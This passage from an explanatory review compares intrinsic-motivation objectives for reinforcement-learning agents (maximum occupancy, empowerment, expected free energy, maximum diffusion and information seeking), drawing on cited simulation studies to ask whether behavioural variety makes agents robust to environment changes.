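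The designer also decides what the agent's state includes. In one simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet, and the pet's position was part of the agent's state. With w_S = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With w_S = 1, the agent left it open almost always, because a roaming pet made the next state less predictable. The agent would not have had this reason to free the pet if its state had left out the pet's position. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe leaving the fence open as a basic form of altruism.

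### Empowerment and the free energy principle

Other theories try to explain purposeful behaviour without an external reward. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens to it. For a plan of n actions, it is the highest mutual information the agent can achieve between the plan and the resulting state, where mutual information is how much knowing one reveals about the other. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps.

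An empowered agent moves to wherever this number is highest and tends to stay there, keeping its options open without using them. In the four rooms, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that such an agent alternated between the middle of a room and the food. With the cart and pole, it kept the pole close to upright, where small pushes lead to very different outcomes.

The free energy principle, developed mainly in neuroscience, describes an agent that tries to stay in the states it expects or prefers to be in. When it chooses actions, it minimises the expected free energy,

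G(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) {ln [p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′)] + G(s′)},

where q is its preferred distribution over states. This formula applies when the agent sees the whole state and has a fixed number of steps.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the best policy is then deterministic, apart from ties. G is an average over actions, as it is for a fixed reward, so mixing actions can't beat always taking the best one. The objective rewards unpredictable states but has no term for unpredictable actions. In a world without randomness, it reduces to ordinary reward maximisation, with a reward of ln q(s′) for reaching s′.

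Kiefer replies that the proof covers only a narrow version of the theory. In a broader version, the agent infers a probability distribution over whole plans, and its objective includes the entropy of that distribution. Kiefer also points out that the agents in these experiments could see everything, so they had no use for the part of the theory about resolving uncertainty.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) addresses the problem of full visibility by using agents that cannot always see whether food is available. The agents live on a 5-by-5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. In the main version, food at each source has a 20% chance of disappearing at each step, and missing food has a 20% chance of returning. An agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. Elsewhere, it relies on a belief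 about whether food is there, which it updates as time passes.

The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources when it had plenty of energy and became much more predictable when its energy fell below about half. The agent that minimised expected free energy usually settled at one source, where it could eat and be certain of what was there. The empowered agent also stayed near one source, but it planned only five steps ahead, too few to reach the other.

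Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also let the free-energy agent choose at random, with a setting that controlled how strongly it favoured its best action. At low settings, its coverage of the grid was equivalent to dividing its time evenly among about 15 of the 25 squares. At the highest setting this fell to about two squares, but the agent lived longer. When its action entropy and lifespan were close to the occupancy agent's, it switched between food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps and the occupancy agent 13.3 times, so random choices again produced less varied routes than a policy that aimed for a varied future.

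The grid makes this result more likely, because the only things worth finding out are at the food sources. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that an agent trying to reduce uncertainty would explore more widely if unknowns were spread throughout its world.

### Giving the agent something to do

An occupancy agent has no assigned task. In the forest, reaching the goal ends the episode. If the agent treats this as having no further choices, reaching the goal is as bad as dying, so it will wander among the trees for as long as it can. The definition of brittleness used so far doesn't apply to this agent, because it has no task return to lose. A designer could score it on survival instead, but designers usually want a machine to do more than survive.

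A designer could place food at the goal and give the agent a small energy store, so that it has to keep going back. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that occupancy agents in the four rooms ate more often when they could store less energy. Lowering the temperature of an agent trained with a food reward and an entropy bonus had a very similar effect. The size of the store, which the designer still has to choose, therefore partly replaces a reward.

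Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that with w_S = 0 their objective is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero. Most of their experiments, including the one with the cat, use this setting. They argue that the usual formulation treats entropy as an aid to collecting reward, which obscures the fact that purposeful behaviour can arise without reward. This is a reasonable point about animal behaviour, but for an engineer the experiments mainly show what an entropy bonus does when it outweighs the reward. Allowing other values of w_S does extend the standard method.

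*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* keeps the task reward and encourages variety in states rather than actions. Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) start from the observation that random actions don't always lead to varied experience. A two-legged robot that moves its joints at random falls over and explores very little. Their agent maximises

Σₜ [r(xₜ, uₜ) + (w/2) ln det C(xₜ)],

where x is the state, u the action and w the weight on variety. The matrix C describes how far the state spreads in each direction over a short interval, and its determinant grows with the volume covered.

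Suppose a robot's spread, measured as a variance, is 1 from north to south but only 0.01 from east to west. Raising the east-west variance from 0.01 to 0.02 earns the same bonus as raising the north-south variance from 1 to 2. The bonus therefore encourages movement in directions the robot would otherwise neglect. Berrueta and colleagues ran a simple test in which a point had to move to a goal, and they made sideways movement progressively harder. Soft actor-critic and a planning method called NN-MPPI eventually failed, although both encourage random actions. The maximum diffusion agent, which was identical to NN-MPPI apart from the new term, kept succeeding.

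However, too much variety hurt performance. A simulated three-segment swimmer swam better as w rose from 1 to 100. Above 100, it covered many states but made poor progress.

### Whether the variety helps after a change

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues never changed the environment after fixing the policy. For the problems they solved numerically, each agent had an exact model of its environment. When they added noise to a room, to half of the track or to the quadruped's surroundings, they computed or trained the policies with the noise present. The disappearing food in the study by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote was also part of the agent's model. These experiments show that an agent can handle disturbances that were included in its model or training, but they don't test an environment shift.

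The occupancy mouse's circuits show why variety doesn't necessarily make an agent robust. The mouse circles in both directions, but every circuit passes through both gaps, so a rock in one gap would block them all. Using both directions would be more useful against a new cat that had learned to expect clockwise circuits. Nobody has reported testing the mouse in either situation.

In the forest, the benefit would depend on the agent's energy. Suppose the goal supplies food. If the agent has energy to spare when it meets the fallen tree, its policy makes varied moves, so it may wander away and find route B. If it has just enough energy to reach the food by route A, it puts almost all of its probability on moving forward, because the occupancy principle reduces variety when a mistake would be fatal. This is sensible if the agent's model is right, but if the model wrongly treats route A as open,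 the agent will keep pushing against the tree until it starves.

Berrueta and colleagues trained swimmers with a light tail or a heavy one, then swapped the tails. Soft actor-critic and NN-MPPI did worse after the swap, even when they moved from a heavy tail to a light one, which is easier to control. The maximum diffusion swimmer did better with the light tail than with the heavy tail it had trained on. More surprisingly, a swimmer trained with a light tail did better with a heavy one than a swimmer trained with the heavy tail.

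This is good evidence that training on varied states can produce behaviour that still works after a change of body. It is weaker evidence for the value of having several strategies, because Berrueta and colleagues didn't count the ways each swimmer could swim or show that it switched between them. They attribute part of the improvement to better exploration with the light tail, which gives the agent more varied data. The maximum diffusion agent was also the only one that could do the task with a heavy tail before any swap, so its lead may partly reflect better learning in general.

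*Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) uses "robust" in another sense. Its simulated foragers had to work out which of two patches was better. At each of ten steps, a forager could take an observation that was right 75% of the time, or commit to a patch and gain or lose 100 points. After each commitment, the better patch could change. One forager maximised its expected reward and the other minimised its uncertainty about the patches.

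The reward-seeker earned more on average, by about 25% to 33% of the value of one correct choice. The gap was largest where rewards were fairly reliable and almost vanished where they were unreliable. But the information-seeker's earnings varied less, and its ratio of average earnings to standard deviation was higher across a wide range of conditions. This advantage grew when both foragers cared less about the future, because the reward-seeker then stopped observing and only committed. In highly changeable or unreliable environments, the information-seeker could even earn more on average.

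Steadier earnings help an animal that starves after one bad day, but they aren't evidence of robustness to an environment shift, because both foragers knew how often the patches changed and how reliable the rewards were. A designer who only wanted steadier earnings could penalise their variance directly.

Information can still help an agent cope with a shift, because a contingent plan depends on finding out what has changed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses small examples to show that seeking entropy is a poor substitute for seeking information. In one, an agent can choose an action that reveals an unknown fact about how its world works. With equal weights on action and state entropy, the best occupancy policy takes that action only a third of the time. In any given world the revealing action has only one possible result,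 so the formula for the two doors gives the same figure if the alternative leads at random to either of two equally good states.

Empowerment fails a similar test. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent chooses between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display that responds to button presses but teaches it nothing about the alarm. If the agent is rewarded for its empowerment at each step, its best policy is always to keep the display, because pressing buttons gives it control over what it sees.

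An occupancy agent has a reason to gather information that helps it stay alive, such as whether a food source is empty. When only action entropy counts, the agent values this information solely for the later choices it makes possible. It would check route A for a fallen tree if a wasted trip might leave it starving, but not merely to learn whether the route was open.
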